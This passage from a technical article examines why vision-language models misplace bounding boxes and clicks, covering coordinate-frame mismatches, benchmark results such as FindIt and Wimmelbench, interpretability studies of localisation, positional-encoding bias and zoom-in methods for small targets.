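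Vision errors don't fit a line like this. The model might box the fountain and clock correctly but put the man's box on someone else. Anthropic separates missed clicks similarly, attributing a consistent offset to mismatched image sizes or to sending the picture before the instruction. Clicks in roughly the right area suggest a tiny target or lost detail, and clicks on the wrong element suggest an ambiguous instruction or lookalikes nearby.

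Checking several objects also helps catch a wrong conversion that only seems to fix the problem. In a crowd, such a conversion may happen to put the man's box on a plausible person, but it is unlikely to also put the other boxes on the fountain and the clock. A 1000×1000 test image hides a missing rescale, because Claude leaves it at its original size, and it hides confusion between grid values and pixels, because the two are identical there. A large, oblong image with objects far from the diagonal exposes all of these mistakes.

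A single out-of-range coordinate can sometimes reveal that the coordinate frame is wrong. In *How are the computer use API coordinates calculated?*, a question on OpenAI's developer forum, Emile reported a click at x = 968, beyond the right edge of the browser window. Mac screenshots can cause the same problem because they often have twice as many pixels along each side as the screen has coordinates, so unconverted clicks land twice as far from the top-left corner as they should. A value of 1001 on a 0–1000 grid is harmless, though. Meta says Muse Spark may return 1001 for an object touching the edge and recommends clipping it to the image boundary.

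### Models that keep the format they learned

*FindIt*, the June 2026 benchmark of box-drawing by general models, shows that asking for a particular coordinate format often has no effect on what the numbers mean.

The researchers tested nine models, six with open weights and three closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They asked for boxes in seven formats. Four used either two corners or one corner with a width and height, each with x or y first. A fifth used the centre with a width and height, and the last two used all four corners, with or without labels. The researchers also tried a prompt that named no format. The models answered in plain text or in JSON, where each box has a named key, and the researchers tried several key names.

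They ran this search on a small sample from Pascal VOC, a photo collection with 20 object classes, using 50 questions for each open model and 20 for each closed one. The table shows plain-text results for requests that named one class, as F1 scores from 0 to 100. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

| Model | Corners, x first | Corners, y first | Corner and size, x first | Centre and size |
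|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 79.8 | 11.4 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.8 | 14.7 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 69.9 | 13.6 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4 | 9.9 | 73.0 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 35.6 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8 | 11.4 | 16.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7 | 37.7 | 22.5 | 31.4 |

Most models do well in one format and badly in the others. Only GPT-5.4 scores fairly consistently across formats, and with 20 questions the differences between its scores mean little.

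The zeros in the last column follow from geometry. If a model ignores the requested format and writes two corners as usual, the program reads the first corner as the centre of the box and the second corner's coordinates as its width and height. The object lies entirely to the right of and below that centre, so it can overlap at most a quarter of the drawn box. The IoU therefore cannot exceed 0.25, and every such answer fails at the 0.5 threshold.

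The researchers confirmed this by rescoring the same answers as corner coordinates. Qwen3-VL's score rose from 0.0 to 69.5, almost exactly its score when asked for corners, and InternVL3's rose from 0.0 to 73.6. The models had found the objects but had written corners, as they usually do, when asked for a different format. Every answer from both models had still counted as following the requested format, because that measure only checks whether a program can parse the answer. A stricter output template has the same weakness, because it can force a model to write four whole numbers but can't ensure that the first is an x coordinate.

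Explaining the format in the prompt, with a one-line definition of the centre, width and height, helped only a little. GPT-5.4 gained roughly ten points, the reasoning version of Qwen3.5 rose from 0 to 20.2, and Gemma-4 improved by about five points. The other open models stayed at 0. Meta says Muse Spark returns coordinates in whatever layout the prompt defines, but *FindIt* didn't test that model.

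Swapping the axes doesn't always reduce the score to zero. Qwen3-VL still scored 13.6 when asked for y first, presumably because large objects near the diagonal overlap their own mirror images. A small target off the diagonal, such as the man, would not.

JSON usually gave better scores than plain text. Gemini's average for one-class requests rose from 37.9 to 58.2, and Qwen3-VL's from 56.9 to 66.0. The name of the key could matter as much as the order of the numbers. Qwen3.5 scored 77.7 with the key "bbox_2d" and 0 with each of the other four. GLM-4.6V averaged 68.3 on referring expressions in text and 10.9 in JSON, but the low score reflects the researchers' program more than the model's ability to find things. The model writes several blocks of boxes in JSON mode, and the program read only the first, which contained a plain list.

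### The scores at each model's best format

After this search, the researchers tested each model on thirteen datasets, using its best text format, its best JSON format and the prompt without a format where that gave usable answers. The datasets cover object classes, referring expressions, video frames and instance detection, in which the model sees a picture of a particular object and has to find that object in another image. Most tests used 1,000 sampled questions. The table gives the average F1 for each model's best format in each task.

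| Model | One class | Several classes | Referring expressions | Instance detection | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 65.5 | 56.6 | 68.3 | 60.0 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 66.9 | 63.8 | 67.8 | 27.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3.5, with reasoning | 63.2 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3.5, without reasoning | 62.2 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 34.5 | 9.0 |
| InternVL3 | 55.0 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 0.5 | 17.9 |
| Gemma-4 | 52.4 | 58.0 | 59.0 | 0.3 | 17.2 |
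| Qwen2.5-VL | 34.2 | 32.7 | 54.2 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.2 | 60.3 | 60.2 | 18.0 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5 | 44.5 | 44.3 | 16.1 | 31.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5 | 27.0 | 23.2 | 0.0 | 11.8 |

*FindIt* concludes that open models locate objects significantly better than closed ones, except in video. On everyday photographs, resizing can't explain the gap, since a 640×480 COCO image is well within Claude's limits. The coordinate unit might explain part of the gap for GPT-5.4. The search varied the order of the four coordinates but not their unit. The researchers read GPT-5.4's answers as pixels, while OpenAI was advising developers to ask that model for coordinates on a 0–999 grid. It is unclear how much the grid would have helped GPT-5.4.

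### Zeros on the largest pictures

HR-InsDet is a set of instance-detection scenes of about 8192×6144 pixels. GLM-4.6V scored 64.1 on the easy scenes and 41.1 on the hard ones, and Gemini scored 17.2 and 4.5. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 and 0.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.0 on both. But GPT-5.4 scored 47.9 on RoboTools, the other instance-detection set, so it can do instance detection on different images.

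The coordinate frame may be part of the reason. The researchers shrank these scenes to 4096×3072 for the closed models to stay within upload limits, then assumed that GPT-5.4 worked on a copy of about 2048×1536 and Claude on one with a long side of about 1,568 pixels. The vendors' current documentation implies smaller copies. OpenAI also applies the 2,500-patch limit to GPT-5.4, which reduces the copy to about 1830×1370. Anthropic lists 1269×952 as the size of a large 4:3 picture after resizing for the older Claude models.

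If the researchers converted the answers with the sizes they assumed, every box landed too close to the top-left corner. For an object in the middle of a scene, a correct answer from Claude would land about 780 pixels too far left and 590 too high, and one from GPT-5.4 would land more than 400 pixels too far left. Either error would be enough to make the model fail on most objects.

Resolution could also explain the zeros, because the closed models saw these scenes at a much lower resolution than most of the open ones. *FindIt* also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched between x first and y first from one question to the next, so no single conversion could have corrected its answers. Resizing doesn't affect coordinates on a 0–1000 grid. Among the models that use this grid, Gemini, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 all scored above zero, but InternVL3 and Gemma-4 scored 0.2 or less. The zeros therefore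 don't show whether GPT-5.4 and Claude failed to find the objects or found them and had their answers misplaced.

Newer models have since come out, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, both listed in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which accepts images of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side. GPT-6 Astra's score in the *GroundingPI* comparison suggests that closed models have at least partly caught up, although the comparison covers points, not boxes. *FindIt* recommends running its short format search on any new model before scoring it.

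## Recognising an object and locating it are separate abilities

Converting coordinates properly fixes every box that was right but read in the wrong coordinate frame. Some boxes are still wrong after that, even though the model has described many of the objects correctly. A common explanation is that recognising an object and locating it are separate abilities, and that models are much better at recognising. If so, a correct description of the man with the flag is weak evidence that the box for him is right.

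### Wimmelbench

The fifty drawings in *How well can LLMs see?* belong to a benchmark called Wimmelbench. The author marked 84 objects in them by hand, giving each a box and a short description of its position, features and neighbours. Most of the objects covered between 0.1% and 1% of the drawing, and the largest covered about 10%.

Claude 3.6 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each had to describe the named object and then give its box. Gemini gave coordinates on its usual 0–1000 grid, with y first. Claude and GPT-4o gave them as fractions of the image's width and height, with x first, because they did slightly worse with Gemini's format. Gemini 1.5 Pro then graded every description, including its own, from 0 (completely wrong) to 3 (mostly or fully right). The author read its reasoning and would have disputed at most a tenth of the grades.

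| Model | Grade 3 | Grade 2 or 3 | Mean GIoU of the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 30% | 73% | 0.13 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | about 30% | 49% | −0.60 |
| GPT-4o | about 30% | 55% | −0.67 |

A box that misses its object completely has a GIoU of 0 or less, so Claude's and GPT-4o's typical box lay well away from the object. About half of their descriptions were at least mostly right, so many good descriptions must have had bad boxes. For example, when asked for a cartoon tiger, Claude described a yellow animal with black stripes at a classroom table in the middle-left of the picture, but its box was somewhere else. Across all the objects, a description's grade correlated only weakly with the GIoU of its box. The correlation was strongest for Gemini.

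Some bad boxes don't fit this pattern. One of the 84 objects was a man waving a white flag, hanging by his jacket from a light fitting at the top left of a brawl. No model's description of him scored more than 1. One model placed him in the far upper right, and another described him as lying on the floor at the bottom right. Those two models never found him, so their boxes are not evidence of a gap between recognising and locating.

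The author also found that an object's size explained about half of the variance in GIoU (R² ≈ 0.5) but was much less related to the description grades. This suggests that small objects are harder to locate without being much harder to describe. However, part of the correlation arises because GIoU penalises the same location error more when the object is smaller. If a square box lands 30% of the picture's width too far right and 30% of its height too far down, the GIoU is −0.98 for an object that covers 0.1% of the picture and −0.47 for one that covers 10%.

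Asking the models to find a telescope that was in none of the drawings tested only recognition. The prompt warned that the object might be missing, but GPT-4o reported finding one almost every time, so its claim to have found an object was almost no evidence that the object was there. Gemini, which made the fewest false finds, also ranked first on descriptions and boxes. Recognition and location were therefore more closely related across these three models than the tiger example suggests.

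Frame errors by the other models may also explain the box scores, since only Gemini was answering in a format its maker had trained it on. The author suspected the prompt too, and admitted being unable to guess coordinates as fractions either.

Nobody seems to have published Wimmelbench results for later models. Their boxes have certainly improved. GPT-6.1 Terra ranks first in object detection, with 84.7%, in *Vision Evals*, a ranking of 68 models by Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools. That is a different test and does not show how the model would do on a crowded drawing.

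### Answers and boxes on the same pictures

A cleaner test asks one model to recognise and locate the same objects in the same pictures. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*. One of their benchmarks, V*, has 191 questions about small details in large photographs, such as an object's colour or which of two objects is on the left. They shrank each photograph, asked the model the question, and separately asked it to box the region needed to answer.

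On photographs shrunk to about a seventeenth of their pixels, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 48% of the questions correctly, but its box covered the centre of the target for only 19%. On photographs shrunk to a quarter, the figures were 70% and 46%. These figures somewhat overstate the gap between recognising and locating, because some correct answers to multiple-choice questions are lucky guesses and the model gave no box for 38% of the questions on the smaller photographs.

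The three models were also shown the true region, cropped from the original photograph and enlarged, beside the shrunken photograph. All three then answered 91% or 92% of the V* questions correctly. When the crop came from the model's own box, between 33% and 78% of the failures that the true crop had fixed remained, depending on the model and benchmark. For these models on heavily shrunk pictures, finding the region was a larger obstacle than recognising what it contained. On ZoomBench, a harder set of questions, the models reached only 39–47% even with the true crop, so they often failed to recognise what the crop showed.

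Scoring can also create an apparent gap between naming objects and locating them. *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026) re-examined a reported gap in a system that combines a language model with an object detector. It estimated that 73% of the supposed failures were valid detections of objects that COCO's annotators had not marked, and only 14.3% were loose boxes on the right object. Wimmelbench and V* are less exposed to this problem because each question is about one marked object.

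### Which visual tokens set the box

Experiments inside the model can separate the two abilities more clearly than scores can. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) altered the visual tokens just before they entered the language model and observed how the answers changed. They used two versions of LLaVA-1.5, which has an older, simple design, and the more recent InternVL-3.5 8B.

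They used COCO photographs. A model can sometimes guess that a kitchen contains a sink without seeing it, so they also made a copy of each photograph with the object painted out. They kept only the objects that all three models found in the original and failed to find in the copy. This left 2,248 objects in 1,720 photographs.

In the locating task, the model had to give a box around a named object, and its score was the average of its pass rates at IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In the naming task, it had to list the objects in the picture, and it passed if the list included the right name.

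| Change to the visual tokens | LLaVA-7B, locating | LLaVA-7B, naming | InternVL, locating | InternVL, naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 58.1 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Object's tokens blanked | 5.9 | 19.4 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Similar number of random tokens blanked | 35.1 | 56.6 | 70.5 | 83.0 |
| Object's tokens shuffled among themselves | 35.3 | 58.4 | 37.7 | 83.2 |
| All tokens shuffled | 1.9 | 62.4 | 4.7 | 81.2 |

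Replacing the vectors of the object's own tokens with an average vector nearly eliminated the models' ability to locate the object and greatly reduced their ability to name it, so both abilities use the same small patch of the image. Replacing one more ring of tokens around the object lowered the locating score to 0.7 for LLaVA-7B and 3.8 for InternVL.

The last row is the strongest evidence that the two abilities are separate. When every visual token was in a random position, InternVL still named 81% of the objects but located almost none. A model can therefore list what is in a picture from the contents of the tokens alone, but it needs their arrangement to predict a box.

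In another experiment the researchers made objects artificially larger by copying randomly chosen tokens from inside the object into the ring of tokens around it, which might put a piece of an eye below the mouth. With one added ring, the models' predicted boxes best fitted the true box enlarged by one token, and with two rings, the true box enlarged by two. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this containerisation, meaning that the model groups the tokens that belong to the object and boxes the area they cover, largely regardless of how the parts are arranged inside.

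The shuffling results fully support this separation only for LLaVA. Shuffling the tokens inside the object left LLaVA-7B's locating score unchanged and lowered LLaVA-13B's by 1.8 points, but it halved InternVL's to 37.7, a drop the paper describes as slight. InternVL could still have found most of the objects, because the score is an average over three IoU thresholds. If every box passed at 0.5 and failed at 0.7 and 0.9, the average would be 33.3. The average can't distinguish many loose boxes from a smaller number of complete misses.

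InternVL also receives every large picture twice, once as detailed tiles and once as a 448×448-pixel thumbnail. Blanking the object in the thumbnail lowered the locating score by 36.4 points, while blanking it in the tiles lowered it by 9.7, so the thumbnail supplies most of the information about location. The naming score fell by 9.5 points with the object blanked in the thumbnail and 6.6 with it blanked in the tiles. For objects smaller than 32×32 pixels, both views were essential, and the locating score fell by 64.8 points without the thumbnail and 54.3 without the tiles.

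The 448×448 thumbnail matters most for locating the man with the flag, but he would be tiny in it. In a thumbnail of the invented picture, he would be about 5 pixels wide and 12 high, which is 7% of the area of one 28×28 visual token.

That last step goes beyond what the study tested. Schaumlöffel and colleagues discarded objects covering less than 0.4% of the photograph, and the man covers about a fourteenth of that area. They also used only photographs with one object of the requested category, so no model had to choose between lookalikes.

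### Separate parts of the model, but one feeds the other

A transformer moves information between tokens with attention heads, small units that each decide which other tokens to draw on and how much. Schaumlöffel and colleagues measured how much each head contributes to naming and to locating. They ran the model on 50 photographs with the object present and on the copies with the object painted out. Then they took one head's output from the first run, inserted it into the second, and calculated

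mediation fraction = (P without object − P with the inserted head) / (P without object − P with object)

P is the perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the correct answer. A fraction of 1 means this one head restores everything the model lost when the object disappeared, and 0 means it restores nothing.

Nearly all heads scored close to 0. The ones that mattered were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL, and they were largely different for naming and locating. The ten most important heads for each task had two in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL, and the top fifty had 15 to 20 in common.

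The two sets still depend on each other. When the researchers switched off the heads that mattered for naming, locating also got much worse. They concluded that the model first identifies the object and then works out how far it extends.

Whether a model locates an object before recognising it may depend on the question. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) had models read a letter from one of several panels, and copied the model's internal vector from its run on one picture into its run on another. Copying the vector in layers 23 to 29 made the model answer with the letter in the second picture that was at the location of the first picture's answer. So the copied vector encoded a location, and the model read the letter only afterwards. Similarly, a model asked what a man is holding has to find him first, whereas a model asked for the man's box has already been told what to look for.

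*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found more overlap between the two abilities. In eleven models, the researchers identified the attention heads that attend most strongly to the correct object while the model writes its box. Switching off the top 20, about 2% of all heads, lowered accuracy on referring expressions by up to 80 percentage points. The boxes remained well formed but landed in the wrong place. The same 20 heads also mattered for questions that need no coordinates. In Qwen3-VL-8B, switching them off lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 51.0% on objects' attributes and from 88.4% to 74.5% on counting, while switching off 20 random heads made almost no difference.

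The two studies probably reached different conclusions because they tested different kinds of recognition. A model can list the objects in a photograph without finding any one of them, and the shuffling experiment shows that it can do this with no layout at all. To state the colour of one particular man's coat, however, it has to find him. A model that correctly describes the man with the flag, including details that apply only to him, has probably attended to the right part of the picture.

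A vision-language model may recognise an object but give the wrong box because it fails at writing the coordinates. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) built boxes directly from the attention maps of a few heads in models such as LLaVA-1.5-7B, without extra training or asking for coordinates. The location was therefore available inside the model in a form a program could read.

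The model also produces the coordinates very late in its layers. In *Readout ≠ Recovery*, Juanico (2026) interfered with the half of Qwen3-VL-4B's internal vector that contributes most to the coordinate tokens. This did no harm in any tested layer up to the 24th, but in layer 34 of 36 it cut the share of objects found by 17 points, from about 59%. When something covered the object, restoring the same part of the vector did not reliably recover the box. The part of the vector that produces the coordinates is thus at least partly distinct from the information that makes them correct.

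Errors can also arise earlier. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) traced the position signals, called spatial IDs, that models attach to the words for objects. In the two models it diagnosed, wrong answers coincided with wrong spatial IDs. In one of them, a LLaVA model, the error seemed to begin in the vision encoder, which had not detected the object properly.

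### How position enters the visual tokens

Attention compares the contents of tokens and does not by itself account for their positions in the image, so a model has to add position information, called a positional encoding. The original vision transformer added a learned vector to each patch, a different one for each grid position.

Many newer models use rotary encoding. They split a token's vector into pairs of numbers, treat each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turn it by

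angle = p × ω

where p is the token's position and ω is a fixed speed that differs from pair to pair. When attention compares a token at position p with one at position q, the difference in their rotation is (q − p) × ω, which depends only on how far apart they are.

A text token needs only one position, but an image token needs a row and a column. Qwen's models give the language model both, as Ge and colleagues explain, while InternVL3 numbers the visual tokens in a single sequence. If a model numbered the 120×68 tokens of the invented picture row by row from 0, the first token that touches the man, in row 46 and column 18, would be number 5,538, and the one directly below it would be 5,658. The numbering doesn't show that these two are neighbours, so the model has to infer that each row is 120 tokens long.

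Schaumlöffel and colleagues showed that models infer where each token sits in the image. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to read a token's row and column from its vector. Positions were easy to read in the early layers of the vision encoder but had largely vanished by its last layers. When the tokens reached the language model, only those at the four corners of the image still carried a strong signal. Inside the language model, the classifier's accuracy rose quickly and peaked around layer 12 or 13 for LLaVA and layer 7 for InternVL, so the language model largely rebuilds the image's layout from a few anchor tokens. Tokens at the ends of rows were easier to place than others, which suggests that the model uses them to work out where each row stops.

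The model has more to rebuild when the picture is large. A 640×480 photograph makes 300 tokens of 32×32 pixels, and the invented picture makes 8,160. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures* that attention spreads more thinly over such long sequences, which weakens the position signals. They base this partly on earlier work, and their own experiments examine what a model does once its position information is unreliable.

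### Errors that lean towards the same numbers

Tao and colleagues found that models do not guess just anywhere in a picture when they lack reliable information about an object's position. They randomly shuffled the positional encodings of the visual tokens in the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, so that each patch kept its content but carried the position of another. They then measured how far apart the predicted points lay, as a fraction of the picture's diagonal.

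When the encodings were shuffled, the answers bunched together in a small part of the picture. The average distance fell from 0.40 to 0.16 for the smaller model and from 0.44 to 0.16 for the larger. On 3840×2160 screenshots, the size of the invented picture, it fell from 0.47 to 0.12 for the smaller model and from 0.50 to 0.15 for the larger.

Tao and colleagues compare these figures with 0.52, the average distance between two random points in a square with sides of 1. This mixes units, because their own distances are fractions of the image diagonal. In a 16:9 image, two random points are on average about 0.36 of the diagonal apart. The bunching is still clear, since 0.16 is less than half of 0.36.

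With shuffled encodings, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 1024 (902 times), 1234 (582 times) and 567 (580 times). The last two look like a placeholder from an example, (1234, 567). The model seems to fall back on numbers that were common in its training text. A frame error would also push the boxes in a consistent direction, but it would move each one by a rule instead of repeating the same few values.

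The same numbers appear when nothing has been shuffled. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of pointing at small targets in high-resolution screenshots, 1024 was the most common coordinate in both models' answers. The smaller model wrote it 397 times, and its next most common number, 1056, only 82 times. Some of those answers will be correct, but the actual positions of buttons and menus would not favour one value so heavily.

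This is good evidence that the models have default numbers and that these influence their ordinary answers. The evidence that the problem grows with resolution is weaker. If it did, the ordinary answers should cluster more tightly on larger screenshots, but they show no such trend. For the smaller model, the average distance was 0.12 at 1920×1080, the smallest size tested, and 0.34 at 6016×3384. At 1920×1080, its answers were closer together with normal encodings than with shuffled ones.

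### Subtracting the default numbers

Tao and colleagues use the shuffled runs to correct the normal one. Their method, Vision-PE Shuffle Guidance (VPSG), needs no training. It changes only how the model picks the digits of a coordinate:

1. **Normal run.** The model reads the picture as usual and assigns a probability, p(v), to each possible next token v.
2. **Shuffled runs.** Three further runs use the same picture with randomly shuffled positional encodings. These show which digits the model favours when it has no usable information about position.
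3. **Averaging.** The method averages the logarithms of the three shuffled probabilities for each token. Call this average b(v).
4. **Scoring.** If the next token is a digit, its score becomes ln p(v) − α × b(v), where α sets the strength of the correction. A small program keeps track of where the model is in the answer, so that commas and brackets keep their normal scores.
5. **Fading.** α is 0.55 for the first digit of each coordinate and shrinks to 0.4 of its previous value at each further digit, giving 0.22, then 0.088.
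6. **Choice.** The model writes the token with the highest score and moves on to the next.

Suppose a model is about to write the x coordinate of the man's left edge, which is 600. The normal run gives "1" a probability of 0.40 and "6" a probability of 0.35, so without correction the model would write "1" and perhaps continue to 1024. In the shuffled runs, "1" averages 0.60 and "6" averages 0.05. The corrected scores are −0.92 + 0.28 = −0.64 for "1" and −1.05 + 1.65 = 0.60 for "6", so the model writes "6". The correction favours "6" because its probability depends on the picture's layout.

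In one ScreenSpot-Pro case, the centre of the target was at (659, 857). The unmodified model put x at 1024, but with VPSG it gave the exact centre.

| On ScreenSpot-Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| With VPSG | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| VPSG with one shuffled run instead of several | 13.0% | 18.6% |
| VPSG with a constant α | 11.9% | 18.2% |
| Seconds per question, without and with VPSG | 3.64 and 5.27 | 4.20 and 5.50 |

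The fading matters more than the averaging. With a constant α, the larger model does worse than with no correction, probably because b(v) is always negative, so subtracting it raises the score of every digit. A strong correction late in the number could then make the model write another digit where it should have written a comma. Tao and colleagues add that models are less sure of later digits, so a strong correction there is more likely to change a correct prediction.

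The gains are small and uneven. On the benchmark's 1,581 questions, the smaller model gave about 26 more correct answers and the larger about 9 more. The smaller model improved from 18.8% to 24.7% on text targets in programming software but got slightly worse on operating-system screens. Tao and colleagues tested only these two models, both from early 2025, so it is not clear whether newer ones have the same default numbers.

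More than four in five answers were still wrong after the correction. VPSG can help only when the normal run already gives the right digit a fair probability but gives a default number a slightly higher one. Targets in ScreenSpot-Pro cover 0.07% of the screen on average, and if the visual tokens contain too little of a target for the model to find it, the right digit never gets that fair probability and VPSG can't help.

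## Targets too small for the resolution

The amount of detail the visual tokens hold about a target depends on the size at which the model receives the picture, so one model may capture the man with the flag fairly clearly while another captures almost nothing of him.

### How many tokens a target gets

A target's share of the picture, the usual measure of how small it is, doesn't determine how many visual tokens it gets. The man covers 0.03% of his picture, and when a service shrinks the picture, his share stays the same but he gets fewer tokens. A 40×60 target in a 640×480 photograph covers 0.8% of it, 27 times the man's share, yet a model that receives both pictures at full size uses the same number of tokens for each target.

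Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGround*, use a measure that follows the tokens instead. They call it the token span, the number of visual tokens across the target's shorter side:

token span = shorter side in original pixels × scale of the copy / side of one token's square

Claude's standard tier shrinks the invented picture to 0.379 of its width, and each token covers 28×28 pixels. The man's 40-pixel span therefore covers 40 × 0.379 / 28 = 0.54 of a token. The table gives the same calculation for the image sizes worked out earlier.

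| Model and setting | Size of the man in the copy | Area, in token squares | Token span | Original pixels along one square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | 15×23 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 74 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 27×40 | 1.4 | 0.96 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | 22×33 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" detail | 40×60 | 2.3 | 1.25 | 32 |

The squares don't line up with the man either. On the high-resolution tier, he partly covers six squares. On the standard tier, most of him falls in a single square, which also contains the edge of the neighbour on his right.

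Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL, which turns each 32-pixel square of an image into one token, on software screenshots. Accuracy rose steeply with target size up to about three tokens across and improved much less beyond that. Having the model look again at an enlarged crop raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points for targets that had spanned less than one token, but did not raise it for targets that had already spanned two.

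By that standard the man is too small at every setting in the table. He would have to be 96 pixels wide to span three tokens on a model with 32-pixel squares. Enlarging the whole picture 2.4 times would make him that wide, but the enlarged picture would need 46,656 tokens, and GPT-6 Astra accepts 30,000. The three-token standard comes from one family of models on one kind of picture, though, and newer models seem to manage with fewer.

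### Lost detail and coarse position

Shrinking an image can destroy the detail that identifies the target. If the man's flag measures 15×10 pixels, it becomes 6×4 pixels on Claude's standard tier, a pale smudge beside a figure 15 pixels wide. The model may still detect a person there, but it has little reason to choose him over the others. Anthropic gives a similar example from computer screens, in which a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840×2160 display is only about 5 pixels wide in a 1280×720 copy. The model can't recover the lost detail from the smaller copy, so it can only guess, and the guess will be a wrong-object error or an empty box.

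In other cases enough detail survives to recognise the target, but the model knows its position only roughly. If a model knows only which square contains the centre of the man, and centres a box of the right size on that square, the box can be off by up to half a square both horizontally and vertically. That is 37 original pixels on Claude's standard tier, 21 on the high-resolution tier and 16 on GPT-6 Astra at full size. The IoU at those offsets would be 0.01, 0.18 and 0.28, all below the 0.5 threshold. On a 400×600 target, the largest of these errors would still leave an IoU of 0.74.

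Real models can do better than that, because a token's vector can also encode where an edge falls within its square, as Hi-Token's tightest boxes suggest. But the encoder gets little information about a person who spans half a token.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WILDROADBENCH*, read models' raw answers and concluded that the models often failed on small objects by attending to the right area but returning a box that was too large or poorly aligned. They had asked 25 models for boxes around potholes, cracks, standing water and other damage in 1,061 drone photographs of Chinese roads, taken from 50 to 200 metres up. Road-maintenance experts had marked the true boxes. No open model found more than 7.1% of the targets smaller than 32×32 pixels, while the strongest one found 32.2% of the medium-sized targets and 39.7% of the large ones.

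The overall scores are consistent with that. Gemini 3 Pro came first with an average precision of 42.1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, it scored 14.7, so many of the boxes that passed at 0.5 can't have fitted closely.

The evidence on small targets is limited. Only 56 true boxes were that small, so 7.1% means four of them. The judgement about badly fitted boxes rests on reading about 50 answers per model, and the only mis-sized box that the paper prints in full may not be mis-sized. It is Qwen3-VL-8B's answer for a pothole, (462, 547, 540, 647). Qwen2.5-VL-32B drew a correct box at (924, 1128, 1140, 1286). Doubling every number in the failed answer gives a box whose IoU with the correct one is 0.61. If both answers are for the same pothole, as the caption suggests, Qwen3-VL-8B may have given an acceptable box that was then read in the wrong coordinate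 frame. This is only a suspicion, because Liu and colleagues did convert each model's answers to the original frame. The pothole is also far too big to count as a small target.

*Seg2Click* (2026) gives better evidence that usable detail often survives. It compares two sizes of Qwen3.5, trained by the same recipe and tested on the same screenshots. Going from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters raised accuracy by 13.9 points on targets covering at most 0.01% of the screen, 11.8 points on those covering 0.01% to 0.1%, and 4.6 points on larger ones. The man with the flag would belong to the middle group. Many of the smaller model's failures were evidently not caused by missing pixels, since the larger model could find the same targets.

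### Looking twice

The usual remedy is to zoom, which takes four steps:

1. **First look.** The model sees the whole picture and gives a rough position.
2. **Crop.** A program cuts a region around that position out of the original file and enlarges it.
3. **Second look.** The model gets the same question with the enlarged crop.
4. **Mapping back.** The program converts the new answer into positions in the original picture.

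If the crop's top-left corner is at (x₀, y₀) and the program enlarged it k times, the conversion is

x = x₀ + x in the crop / k

and likewise for y. Suppose the first look puts the man at (560, 1460), which is 60 pixels too far left and 70 too high. The program cuts out a region of 640×360 pixels centred on that point, with its top-left corner at (240, 1280), and enlarges it four times to 2560×1440. That just fits within the limits of Claude's high-resolution tier, so Claude doesn't shrink it. The man now measures 160×240 pixels and spans 5.7 tokens. If the model boxes him perfectly, it returns (1440, 880, 1600, 1120). His left edge is at 240 + 1440/4 = 600 and his top edge at 1280 + 880/4 = 1500. The other two sides come out at 640 and 1560.

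The second look also makes each mistake smaller. A box that is 10 pixels off in both directions in the enlarged crop is only 2.5 pixels off in the original, which gives an IoU of 0.82. The same 10-pixel mistake in Claude's copy of the whole picture would give an IoU of 0.31. For a model that answers on a 0–1000 grid, one grid step is 0.64 original pixels in the crop, compared with 3.84 in the whole picture, so rounding error becomes negligible.

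Cutting the crop from the original file restores detail that shrinking removed. Enlarging the crop beyond its original size spreads the target over more tokens, which seems to help even though it adds no detail.

A developer can also let the model choose the region. Anthropic's computer-use tool has a zoom setting that lets Claude inspect part of a screen at higher resolution before it clicks, and Anthropic recommends it for crowded interfaces. In Anthropic's tests, splitting a screenshot into tiles and sending them separately did not improve click accuracy. This is a little surprising, because tiles also give each target more pixels. Perhaps the model lost more by not seeing the rest of the screen than it gained from the extra detail.

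### When the first look picks the wrong place

Zooming in helps only if the first answer is roughly right. In the example, the crop contains the whole man only if the first look lands within 300 pixels of his centre horizontally and 150 vertically. If it instead lands on a man with a white umbrella near the top right, the man with the flag is outside the crop and the second look can't find him. Models often report objects that aren't there, as the telescope test showed, so the model will probably draw a neat box around somebody else.

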